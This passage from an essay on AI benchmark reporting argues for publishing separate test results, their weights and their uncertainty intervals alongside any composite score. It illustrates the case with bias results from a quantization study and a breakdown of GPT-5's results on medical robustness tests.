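A profile reports each test result separately. The argument for a single score is that anyone choosing a model will weigh the results somehow, and a published formula is easier to check than a private impression. A formula fixed in advance also stops a developer from quoting only the favourable tests. Without one, a developer could use the medical results to advertise o4-mini's first places on image removal and reordering and leave out its last place on image substitution.

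A single score is least controversial when one model does at least as well as another on every test, because any positive weights then rank the two in the same order. None of the ten pairs among the five medical models meets this condition, so every ranking of them depends on a judgement about which tests matter more.

People with different needs would make that judgement differently. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) argue that when models are ranked by users' votes, a single quality score can misrepresent groups who want different things from a model. They design a ranking whose top places must satisfy a broader range of users. The standard method could fail this requirement on data from LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers.

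A measure of unevenness can be reported alongside the average. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) proposes one called Harmony, which is high when performance is spread evenly over the parts of a benchmark. Removing items from overrepresented parts substantially shifted overall scores on benchmarks with low Harmony but had comparatively little effect on scores for the other benchmarks. Harmony should be reported with accuracy, because a model that is equally bad at everything also produces a high value.

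El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues reported a profile of separate scores in *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (August 2026). They examined whether more efficient ways of running a test change its conclusions. One such way was to store the models' numbers in 4 bits instead of 16. They used 2,000 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. Half of the questions include the information needed to answer them. The other half don't, so a sound model should not pick a person.

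| Model | Change in accuracy, all questions | Information missing | Information provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −4.45 points | −9.10 | +0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | −4.20 points | −7.20 | −1.20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | −7.05 points | +0.30 | −14.40 |

All three models got somewhat worse on the overall figures, but the separate figures show that the Qwen models mainly lost accuracy when the information was missing, while Gemma lost it when the answer was available. Gemma's average bias score improved from 2.84 to 2.24 even though its accuracy fell, so someone who looked only at bias would have called the cheaper version better.

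El Kady and colleagues decline to combine these results into a pass or fail. They argue that the acceptable change depends on the application, and they had not designed their experiments to test a fixed limit. That is reasonable for a study with many kinds of reader, but a developer who has to approve or reject the cheaper version still needs a limit. Applying that limit to each part of the profile instead of the overall score can change the decision. Both Qwen models pass if the limit is a loss of 5 points overall, but fail if the same limit applies to each half.

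### What to publish beside a composite score

A composite score can be useful if readers can also see the separate results it combines. The table shows a possible breakdown for GPT-5 on the medical tests. The intervals are calculated from the published accuracies, assuming the two conditions are independent. Comparing the conditions question by question would probably make the intervals narrower.

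| Test and condition | Questions | Unchanged | Changed | Difference in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image removal, JAMA | 1,141 | 86.6% | 82.9% | −3.7 (−6.6 to −0.7) |
| Image removal, NEJM | 743 | 80.9% | 67.6% | −13.3 (−17.7 to −8.9) |
| Image removal, questions that need it | 175 | 66.3% | 37.7% | −28.6 (−38.6 to −18.5) |
| Reordering, no image | 175 | 37.7% | 32.0% | −5.7 (−15.7 to +4.3) |
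| Reordering, with image | 175 | 66.3% | 70.9% | +4.6 (−5.1 to +14.3) |
| All wrong options replaced, no image | 175 | 37.7% | 20.0% | −17.7 (−27.0 to −8.4) |
| All wrong options replaced, with image | 175 | 66.3% | 90.9% | +24.6 (+16.4 to +32.8) |
| Image substitution | 40 | 83.3% | 51.7% | −31.7 (−51.0 to −12.3) |

The score of 0.83 gives no hint that the largest loss comes from the smallest test, with an interval almost 40 points wide.

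The report should also state what a sound model would do on each test, list the weights and the reasons for them, and give the smallest change in the weights that would alter the ranking.

Results tables need a separate column for refusals under every condition. GPT-4o failed 169 of the 175 questions without images, but Gu and colleagues don't say how many of those failures were refusals and how many were wrong diagnoses, which a hospital would want to know.
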